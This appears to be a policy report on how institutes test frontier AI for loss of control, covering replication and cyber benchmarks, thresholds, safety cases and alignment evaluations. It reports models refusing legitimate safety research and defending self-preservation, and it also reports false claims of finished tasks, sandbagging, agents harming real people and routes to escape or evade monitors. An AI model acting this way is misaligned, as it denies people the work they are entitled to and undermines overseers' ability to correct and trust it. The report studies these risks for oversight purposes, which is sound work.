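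The report defines self-replication as models making copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so", but RepliBench's tasks give the agent instructions, for example to open an account or to build a control system to a fixed specification. The rise from 5 to 60 percent is evidence about capability and doesn't measure how often a model would try to replicate on its own initiative.

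AISI wrote in the same report that there was no evidence yet of models attempting this spontaneously. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made the broader claim that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That claim is now out of date because agents in one of AISI's cyber tests have since acted against real people and organisations.

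Some models didn't make a full effort even when told to. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks they had never started, refuse after noticing that the environment was a simulation, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. This behaviour makes a model look less capable than it is, whether or not it underperforms deliberately.

The newest public RepliBench scores appear to date from the third quarter of 2025, and some of the weaknesses may have disappeared since then. AISI expected models to get much better at the identity check because image generators had improved after it ran the tests.

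### Longer tasks and a faster trend

An agent that escaped human control would have to work for long periods without help, so institutes also measure how long a task a model can handle. According to the Trends Report, the best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from less than 5 percent in late 2023 to more than 40 percent by mid-2025.

AISI tracks cyber tasks in the same way. Hacking matters for loss of control because an agent might need it to steal its own weights, take over other machines or hide from the people looking for it. The usual measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a given probability. Length here means the time a human expert would need, however fast the model works. Testers fit a curve to the results, which in its simplest form is

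P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

where t is the time an expert would need, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Demanding more reliability shortens the horizon considerably. With b equal to 1, a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of 15 minutes or less.

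The Trends Report found that the 50 percent horizon for cyber tasks rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated a doubling time of about eight months and called this an upper bound, so the horizon could have doubled faster.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, soon replaced that estimate with a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, this time for 80 percent reliability. The horizon grows a little less than threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months. Part of the difference arises because the new estimate covers only the period since reasoning models appeared, while the old trend went back to early 2023 and included slower years.

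The faster rate does not depend on any single model. When AISI left models out one at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated for software tasks from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then performed substantially above the 4.7-month trend. AISI said it could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of an even faster trend.

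The doubling rate makes the human times look more certain than they are. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and few people had attempted those. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test could no longer measure the model's limits.

### Tests of AI research ability

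An AI system that could do AI research would also threaten human control, by speeding up the development of more capable models until testing and safeguards fell behind. AISI's autonomy tests include simplified research and development tasks, but the Trends Report describes them only in outline, so outsiders can't judge how closely the tasks resemble the work of an AI company.

Software tests give some indirect evidence. In MirrorCode, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, models have to rebuild existing programs from scratch. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, cites one result in which a recent model made progress on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks. In October, AISI tested whether coding agents could recreate published AI tools for biology from limited information. AISI mainly wanted to find out whether restricting access to such tools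 works, but rebuilding a system from a paper is also a common task in AI research.

These tests measure research engineering, in which an agent can run its code and see whether it works. Researchers also have to choose a question, design an experiment and decide what an ambiguous result means, sometimes waiting weeks for an answer. AISI thinks more computing power helps agents most when they can check their own work, and may help less when feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. Success on hour-long software tasks is therefore stronger evidence that a model can carry out experiments than that it can run a research programme.

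AI researchers make different predictions about the automation of their own work. In 2024 AISI funded Epoch AI to interview some of them about these predictions and ask how they would test AI systems for the relevant abilities.

### Tests by several institutes

The UK and US institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly. Their first two joint reports, which AISI dates to November and December 2024, were on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1. In July 2026 they assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) on cyber tasks.

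The same month, AISI compared closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

That comparison matters for self-replication as well as for hacking. An agent built on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, so it can replicate without the skills tested in the first domain of RepliBench. No single company can shut down every copy of such a model. If open models are only months behind closed ones, governments have only months to prepare after a dangerous ability is found in a closed model.

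A larger group of institutes ran a joint exercise on agents in July 2025. Singapore's institute led the tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the tests of cybersecurity. The participants used tasks from public benchmarks and were more interested in how to test agents than in ranking the models. They had learned from earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". If two institutes get different scores for the same model, the reason may be that they tested it differently.

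### How weak elicitation hides abilities

The biggest methodological choice is how hard the testers try to get the model to succeed. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several ways to help a model after training:

- prompts that encourage it to plan or to divide up a task;
- tools such as a command line or internet access;
- several attempts, from which the testers choose the best;
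- agent software, often called a scaffold, that guides the model through repeated rounds of work;
- several copies of the model that criticise one another's answers.

Such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. An institute that leaves them out is in effect testing a much weaker model than the one it needs to assess.

The Trends Report measures how much agent software improves a model's performance. AISI compared the strongest models running in a minimal scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers, using SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering. The gap in average success rate was widest in late 2024, at almost 40 percent. The newest model in a minimal scaffold generally did not match the best agent of the previous generation. A tester using only a minimal scaffold could therefore have rated a new model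 below the performance people were already getting from an older one.

The gap had narrowed by the time of the report, possibly because newer models need less help. But AISI could not rule out two other explanations, that the test had become too easy or that developers had not yet adapted their agent software to the latest models.

AISI also spent two weeks improving the prompts, tools and structure of its own agent for cyber tasks. With the same model, the agent's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13 percent as many tokens to reach a 25 percent success rate. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and testers use them to measure and limit how much computing power an agent uses on a task.

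The token limit can matter as much as the software. For its task-length trend, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. AISI reports that raising the cap to 50 million increases the 80 percent horizon of the best recent models from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the set was 12 hours in May, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation unless AISI has added longer ones.

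A cap on tokens mostly affects the hardest tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so a low cap understates their ability more and makes progress look slower than it is. For models released in the year before July 2026, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would cut a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9.

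More computing power raises models' scores much more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks and used AISI's results from two sets of cyber tasks. They gave the models large token budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. Almost doubling the largest usual budget added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that people already run with generous budgets. Raising the budget to more than 600 times the usual one added about 0.3 points on HealthBench, which covers medical questions.

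Elicitation can also overstate a model's capabilities. In half of their runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, repeated attempts raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by 25 points, compared with 9 when the models had to judge their own answers. The main results also count an attempt as a success if any submitted answer is right, even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. An agent trying to escape control would get some feedback on whether its actions had worked, since it could see whether a server was running, but it would find it much harder to tell whether anyone had noticed what it was doing.

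AISI acknowledges that it probably understates what models can do. In the Trends Report, it said it often can't train a model further for a test, doesn't give models as much computing power as they could use, and doesn't always build special software for a task.

### How simplified tasks overstate success

Simulated tasks can also make a model seem more capable than it is. RepliBench uses simulated cloud providers and payment companies where it can, and AISI warns that a model that passes might not succeed at the same task in a real setting. A real provider might notice an odd payment or close the account a day later.

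Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks, are more realistic tests because an agent has to connect many steps. In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with them. In its May 2026 results, Mythos Preview completed one range, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts and another, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. But these ranges simulated small, undefended networks, and the agent started with access to them.

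AISI then built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports on the hardest so far, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models solved it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing power.

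This is strong evidence that frontier models can plan and carry out a long attack by themselves, which they could barely begin a year earlier. It is weaker evidence that they could do so against a well-run company. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the network and that a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which makes sense in a test of capability but means the result does not describe the versions the public can use.

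For loss of control, the lack of a security team is the most important of these gaps, because a range without defenders can't test whether people would stop the agent in time. AISI said in May that it was working on ranges with active defences.

Simplified tasks can make a model look more capable than it is, and weak elicitation can make it look less capable. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and their importance depends on what a government wants to conclude. If a model fails a simplified task after a serious effort at elicitation, it would probably fail the harder real task too, so the simplification strengthens the evidence that it lacks the capability. If the effort was weak, the failure shows very little. If a model passes, elicitation was evidently good enough, and the open question is how much easier the test was than the real task.

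Even when an AI agent convincingly fails a test, the result only covers the routes that the test's designers thought of. AISI limits its conclusion from RepliBench to "the model we are considering", meaning its own account of how replication would work. An agent that found another route could replicate even if it failed some of the tasks.

More realistic tests would reduce the second error, but they carry their own risks. AISI had given agents internet access in its cyber tests because a real attacker would have it, and a few agents used it to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered how it designs them. By the start of October it was able to resume most of its testing.

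## Capability thresholds and the arguments built on them

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a company has to strengthen its safeguards or make a new decision about the model. Thresholds are set in advance because a government can't act on a test score until someone has decided which scores are too high.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a good threshold as half of an if-then pair. The "if" is a measurable sign of risk, such as a score on a replication test, and the "then" is a measurable standard for the safeguards, such as the share of simulated escape attempts that a monitor must catch. If the company can't meet that standard, it should pause development or deployment until it can. Setting both in advance matters because a company that has just paid to train a model has strong reasons to find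 its risks acceptable.

### Compute thresholds

One well-known EU threshold is based on training compute rather than capability. The EU's strictest duties apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that this figure covered every frontier model of the time and may change. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the EU also uses a lower figure, 10²³ operations, in its guidelines on which models count as general-purpose.

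Training compute is convenient for regulators because a company can calculate it before training a model, and poor test results can't conceal it. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because better prompts and tools can make a model more capable without more training compute. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but if better prompts and tools improved its performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, it would perform like a model at the threshold.

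The compute threshold only selects models for scrutiny. A company whose model crosses it has to assess the model's risks, and the model may turn out to be harmless. The company applies thresholds on measured capability later, when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

### The EU procedure for loss of control

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a company can make that decision. Its Safety and Security chapter is the most detailed public procedure of its kind. A company that signs the Code agrees to complete the procedure before it puts a model on the European market.

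The company identifies the large-scale risks that its model might pose and lists them. It must also consider four risks that the Code names, including loss of control, even if it has decided that its model is only a coding assistant.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios, also known as threat models, that describe how the harm could come about. A scenario for loss of control might describe a software agent that copies itself to a rented server after learning that engineers plan to replace it. The Code asks for an "appropriate" number of scenarios in appropriate detail, so the company has a lot of freedom.

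The company has to test what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what its tools and access would allow. Some of the testing must be open-ended, to look for behaviour that nobody predicted. Testers should use the best available elicitation methods and give the model the kinds of tools it will have in use. They should also get enough time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

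Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A company can proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It can also proceed without them if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks and raise no materially different scenario, and the company must know of no other reason to expect more risk. This second exemption saves work on minor models, but for loss of control it depends on benchmarks that can miss a change in behaviour.

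The company estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. It may give numbers, but a label such as "moderate" is enough. Accepting labels is realistic because nobody has a calibrated probability for loss of control, but two companies can use the same label for very different levels of risk.

The company then compares its findings with a series of risk tiers, which are the Code's capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, though a company can add propensities or risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A company must use tiers for the four named risks, but it can use different criteria for other risks if tiers don't suit them.

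A company might set one tier at the point where an agent can open accounts and rent servers, and a higher tier at the point where it can also set up a working copy of itself and keep control of that copy. The company has to describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

The safety margin allows for the possibility that the model improves after the assessment, that the tests understated its abilities, or that the safeguards fail or are bypassed. The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be.

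The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment.

The company makes this decision itself. It sends the EU AI Office a report that justifies the decision, explains the safety margin and lists the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on sale, but the office can let a company acting in good faith send the full version up to 15 business days later. The procedure does not require officials to approve a release. Under the AI Act, they can demand changes or take a model off the market, but they may be reviewing a model that people already use.

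After release, the company has to monitor the model and update its report if the justification has weakened, for instance because the model has gained new tools or a similar model has come close to causing a serious incident. For its most capable models, it normally sends an update at least every six months.

### American and British arrangements

In the United States, the government sets a capability threshold that outsiders can't see. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for testing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies are to build a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet its threshold. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to those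 models before their release to selected partners.

In early November, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" that officials would not release the framework's contents. Keeping the tests themselves secret could stop developers from training their models to pass them and foreign governments from learning what American agencies worry about. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes that independent research centres with security clearance check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision.

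Even a perfect version of this threshold would cover only part of the risk of losing control. Hacking could help an agent escape, but an agent could also sabotage safety research or hide its activity from monitors. A cyber benchmark might miss both of those abilities.

In Britain, AISI can warn a developer that its safeguards are too weak for a model's capabilities, but the developer decides what to do. AISI's influence therefore depends on how persuasive its evidence is.

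| Arrangement | What the threshold measures | Who sets it | What happens when a model crosses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | EU | The company must assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers for each risk | Each company | The company applies the safeguards it planned, and may not proceed if the risk is unacceptable |
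| California's SB-53 | Whatever the company's framework covers | Each company | The company follows its own framework or risks a fine |
| US voluntary framework | Cyber capabilities, on a classified benchmark | National Security Agency | The government asks for up to 30 days of early access |
| UK | No legal threshold | Not applicable | AISI advises and the company decides |

### Thresholds that companies wrote

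The EU and California both rely on companies to write the thresholds that will bind them. Under California's SB-53, large developers must publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a regulator will struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to act "as appropriate".

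One study scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores aren't only due to impossible standards. The scores measure what companies promised in writing, and a company might do better or worse in practice.

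Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Several companies also judged their risks relative to their competitors'. If each company accepts whatever risk the others accept, standards can fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules.

Companies can also rewrite a threshold as a model approaches it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes revised thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz does not object to the substance of the research threshold but thinks the biological weapons threshold has become too narrow. He expects any leading company to get around a threshold if the model that crosses it seems harmless, and to act cautiously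 if a model seems dangerous but technically stays below it.

That may produce sensible decisions while the people in charge have good judgement, but then their judgement protects the public and the threshold adds little. Mowshowitz accepts that companies need some freedom to relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. He wants the rules to be much harder to change, particularly when a company is about to release a model.

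Companies know more than governments about what their models can do and which safeguards are practical, so it makes sense for them to draft the thresholds. The EU Code limits their discretion somewhat by requiring signatories to justify their tiers, give the EU AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, and explain every later change. This works only if the office has enough experts to reject a weak tier.

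### The inability argument

A company whose model is below a threshold usually defends it with an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it can't do what the harm would require. The argument has four premises:

1. The harm requires capability C.
2. A test would reveal C if the model had it.
3. The model lacks C.
4. This will stay true while people use the model.

If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows without anyone having to establish what the model would do if it had the capability. This makes the argument attractive, because capabilities are easier to test than propensities. But each premise can be false.

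Arguments built on capability thresholds assume that a harm requires a particular capability. This premise can be very secure for a narrow harm. For example, an agent can't set up a copy of itself on a new server if it can't operate a server. The premise is less secure for loss of control, which is much broader and can happen by different routes that need different abilities.

Anthropic considers eight routes. One is the familiar case in which a model copies its weights out of the company and operates on its own. In others, a model deliberately does poor safety research, hides flaws in software, or poisons the data that will train later models. A model doesn't need to rent a server or pass an identity check to poison training data from inside the company, so failing a replication test would not rule out that route.

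Mowshowitz doubts that even a good list of eight routes can represent all the others. Anthropic has thought about how to block the routes on its list, so its success with them is little evidence of how it would handle one it hadn't considered. He also objects that its threat model focuses on intentional harm, since much of the damage in OpenAI's recent failures was incidental to what the agents were trying to do.

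Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a capability only if a model with that capability would have passed. A capable model may fail because testers did not draw out its best performance or because it underperformed on purpose.

Another problem is that the strongest models pass too many tests for the results to show the limits of their abilities. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR couldn't find the limit. It still concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR drew on past trends, information from Anthropic and mistakes it had seen the model make, such as a poor choice of what to measure in an open-ended research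 task.

METR's judgement may well have been right, but it is a different kind of evidence from a failed test. A failed test shows something specific that the model didn't do. Once a model passes nearly every test, evaluators have to argue from its weaknesses on less strictly defined tasks, where experts can disagree about how serious a mistake was. The problem has continued, and the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

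Outside testers also work under tight limits. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September, half of what the EU Code suggests for most tests, and used five tasks. METR described the work as preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any particular Anthropic threshold. METR may therefore test a model before release without checking whether it has crossed a threshold.

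**Whether the model lacks the capability.** Suppose the test is a good one and the model fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the highest success rate that is still compatible with n failures in a row, at 95 percent confidence, is

highest plausible success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

AISI usually gives a model ten attempts at a task. If the model fails all ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, and it would take about 300 failures in a row to bring that figure down to 1 percent. Ten attempts are enough to follow a trend across many tasks, but too few to show that a model can't do one dangerous thing, especially if thousands of copies will have the chance to try.

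Results close to a threshold are also hard to judge. Anthropic's policy has an early-warning threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. In August the company publicly described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of its report, where it accepted that the speed-up might plausibly have exceeded twofold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

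An error of less than 2 percent would put that figure over the threshold, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

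If the threshold is 2, the danger is essentially the same at 1.97, because the threshold is an administrative line and doesn't mark a physical change. Rather than treat 1.97 as safe and 2 as unsafe, a government would do better to ask for the range of plausible values and treat the threshold as crossed once a substantial part of that range lies above it.

### How long an inability argument lasts

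The premise that a model will continue to lack a capability is the one most likely to fail with time. Suppose that a model can handle tasks that take a person one hour, and that a company has set a threshold at eight hours. The number of doublings left is

log₂(8 ÷ 1) = 3

The company's models will reach the threshold in 24 months if the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every eight months, and in 12 months if it doubles every four. Both rates are plausible, since AISI's two estimates of the doubling time for cyber tasks were about eight months and 4.7 months.

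Those dates apply to new models. The model already in use doesn't improve just because time passes, but the people who use it can give it better tools. If new agent software doubles the length of task it can handle, it moves from one hour to two, and only two doublings are left:

log₂(8 ÷ 2) = 2

If later models benefit from the same software, the company now has 16 months at the slower rate or 8 at the faster one.

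| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three doublings left | 24 months | 12 months |
| Two doublings left, after a twofold gain from tools | 16 months | 8 months |

Larger jumps are possible. AISI found a roughly sevenfold gain when it raised the token limit on its cyber tasks, which equals about 2.8 doublings. If the one-hour result in the example came from a test with a low token limit, and the same gain applied, the model could already handle seven-hour tasks. New models would then cross the threshold in less than two months, even at the slower rate.

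Progress can also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the example, doubling the pace cuts a 24-month margin to 12 months. Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

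The same arithmetic gives a way to choose a safety margin. If a company needs six months to build the safeguards that an eight-hour model would require, it has to start while its best model is still below the threshold:

- with a doubling time of eight months, at 8 ÷ 2^(6/8), or about 4.8 hours;
- with a doubling time of four months, at 8 ÷ 2^(6/4), or about 2.8 hours.

A margin that was generous under the slower trend is therefore too small under the faster one. The EU Code leaves the size of the margin open, so the EU AI Office could reasonably ask a company to estimate how fast capabilities will grow, how much it will gain from better tools, and how long its safeguards take to build.

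### What replaces the argument above a threshold

A safety case, as Stelling and colleagues define it, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. The simplest kind is an inability argument, in which the company argues that the model lacks the dangerous capability. Once a model has that capability, the main alternatives are a control argument, that safeguards prevent harm even if the model is capable of it, and an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

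To support a control argument, a company might tell a model to evade its monitors and count how often it succeeds. The argument still depends on the model being unable to beat the monitors. A more capable model may be able to, so the company has to repeat the trials with each new one. An alignment argument avoids that weakness, but it needs evidence about how the model behaves when nobody has told it to misbehave, and a model might behave well in a test and badly elsewhere.

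Anthropic's August report is one of the most detailed public attempts to combine all three. The company had practised the format a year earlier, when Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, assessed the models then in use. The 2026 version divides misalignment into known problems, unknown problems that affect a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown problems that appear only in certain contexts. For each kind, the risk is

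risk = probability that the problem exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

Anthropic then argues that broad hidden misalignment is very unlikely (an alignment argument) and that people or safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm from the other two kinds (a control argument).

Both rest partly on the models lacking certain capabilities. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act without leaving signs in their written reasoning or actions. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

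An invented example shows how much can depend on such a claim. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has strong covert capabilities. If it doesn't, safeguards fail to prevent 5 percent of the harm it might cause, and if it does, they fail to prevent 80 percent. The average is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80% = 12.5%

Nearly two-thirds of the total comes from the unlikely case. A company could greatly improve its ordinary monitoring and barely reduce the total, so evidence about covert capabilities would be more useful.

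METR's outside review found a similar weakness in this argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

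The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Their agreement is therefore useful evidence that the risk was low in July 2026, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could keep a more capable model safe. If limited capability is the main reason for confidence, confidence should fall with each new model unless the other arguments improve.

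In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but METR would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Evidence from public use isn't available when a company decides whether to release a model, but it can support a decision to keep a model in use or to release another that is only slightly more capable.

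Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. He points out that the company had unintentionally given models open internet access in 141,006 test runs, and discovered this only when it reviewed its records after the events at OpenAI. Anyone making a control argument has to count such failures as evidence about how well the monitors work, even when the failures cause little damage.

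Many company frameworks are weakest on what should happen after a loss-of-control threshold is crossed. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry, and that companies usually described open research directions instead of measures they could put in place. Without such measures, the remaining option is to pause, but most of the frameworks say only that the company "may consider" major steps of this kind, and don't make clear who makes the final decision.

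## Alignment evaluations: what models do when not told to misbehave

Much of the evidence for an alignment argument comes from alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to its intended goals and limits. Testers give the model legitimate work and an opportunity to overstep, then count how often it oversteps.

### How an alignment evaluation works

The testers begin with one step of a threat model. For example, an AI research assistant inside an AI company might sabotage the safety research it is assigned, which would make later models more dangerous. To test for this, the testers could ask a model to write training examples that will make another model less likely to resist being shut down. The request is legitimate, but the model could sabotage the work by writing examples that look fine but have no effect. The testers run many variations of the scenario and keep a full record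 of each run.

A second language model usually grades the records, using a description of what good work, poor work and sabotage would look like. People then check the runs it flags, which is essential when sabotage is rare. If one run in 1,000 contains sabotage, and the grader catches all of it but also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other runs, about ten of every eleven flags will be false alarms. Human review of the flagged runs removes these errors, but it doesn't find sabotage that the grader missed.

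Running such a test on real systems could do serious damage, so AISI often simulates everything around the model. It uses Petri, an open-source tool in which another language model, the evaluator, writes the user's messages and makes up the results when the tested model tries to open a file or run a program.

The evaluator has to improvise convincingly and often fails. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that without enough guidance, the evaluator invented suspiciously convenient tools and returned obviously fake results. They made the simulation more realistic by copying the tools and working patterns of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The tested models then struggled to tell simulated everyday tasks from real ones, though they could recognise the sabotage scenarios when asked.

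The evaluator can also return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different approach, which it often does after a refusal. One run can therefore have several endings. If a model refuses in the first two of three branches and cooperates in the last, its refusal rate for that run is 100 percent if testers count a refusal on any branch, 67 percent if they average over the branches, and zero if they count only the last one.

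Testers make other choices that can change the result just as much, including how hard they push the model to misbehave. In most of the sabotage study, the evaluator had instructions to "get the target model to sneakily sabotage the task". This sometimes led it to distort harmless work, such as by turning a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about doing students' homework for them. Some models refused the altered task, so a scenario meant to test behaviour in routine research no longer did so.

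Evaluators also choose how clearly to state the rules. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that an explicit instruction to avoid actions humans would disapprove of had one of the largest effects on models' behaviour. Including such an instruction shows whether a model obeys it, but a test that omits it may show what the model does when its instructions don't cover a situation.

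Testers also decide whether to leave safeguards on. Companies run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests or actions, alongside their models. Testers can see what a model attempts when the classifiers are off, and what would get through to the outside world when they are on. A government needs both results, but only the test without classifiers measures the model's propensity to misbehave.

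Finally, testers often adjust a scenario until the model misbehaves. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehaviour in the first versions of their tests, so they changed the tests to produce some. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but the resulting rate depends on how hard the testers searched. A 10 percent rate in a scenario built to tempt a model doesn't mean that the model misbehaves in 10 percent of its ordinary work. It is safer to compare several models on the same scenarios, or one model on two versions of a scenario that differ in a single respect.

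### Sabotage of safety research

AISI's case study tested four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5. Each played a research assistant inside a frontier AI company. Souly and colleagues built the scenarios by varying four things:

- the purpose of the research, which was either sensitive, such as making a model less protective of itself, or routine, such as improving its mathematics;
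- the work itself, such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor;
- whether the research would change the tested model or a different one;
- whether the model worked alone or with a user.

The team found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. The grading model flagged a small share of runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. In most of these, the tested model had made a poor choice and given a reasonable justification for it. The team thought the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario, but it could not completely rule out deliberate sabotage.

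Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help with the sensitive research, while Opus 4.1 refused much less often and GPT-5 rarely. Sometimes the models objected to the aim of the research, arguing for instance that a model's self-preservation was valid in certain circumstances. At other times they said that an AI system should not help to train itself, or that changes to a production model needed human approval. Opus 4.5 refused somewhat less when it could reason before answering. In some of those runs it considered refusing, then decided that it was overthinking and did the work.

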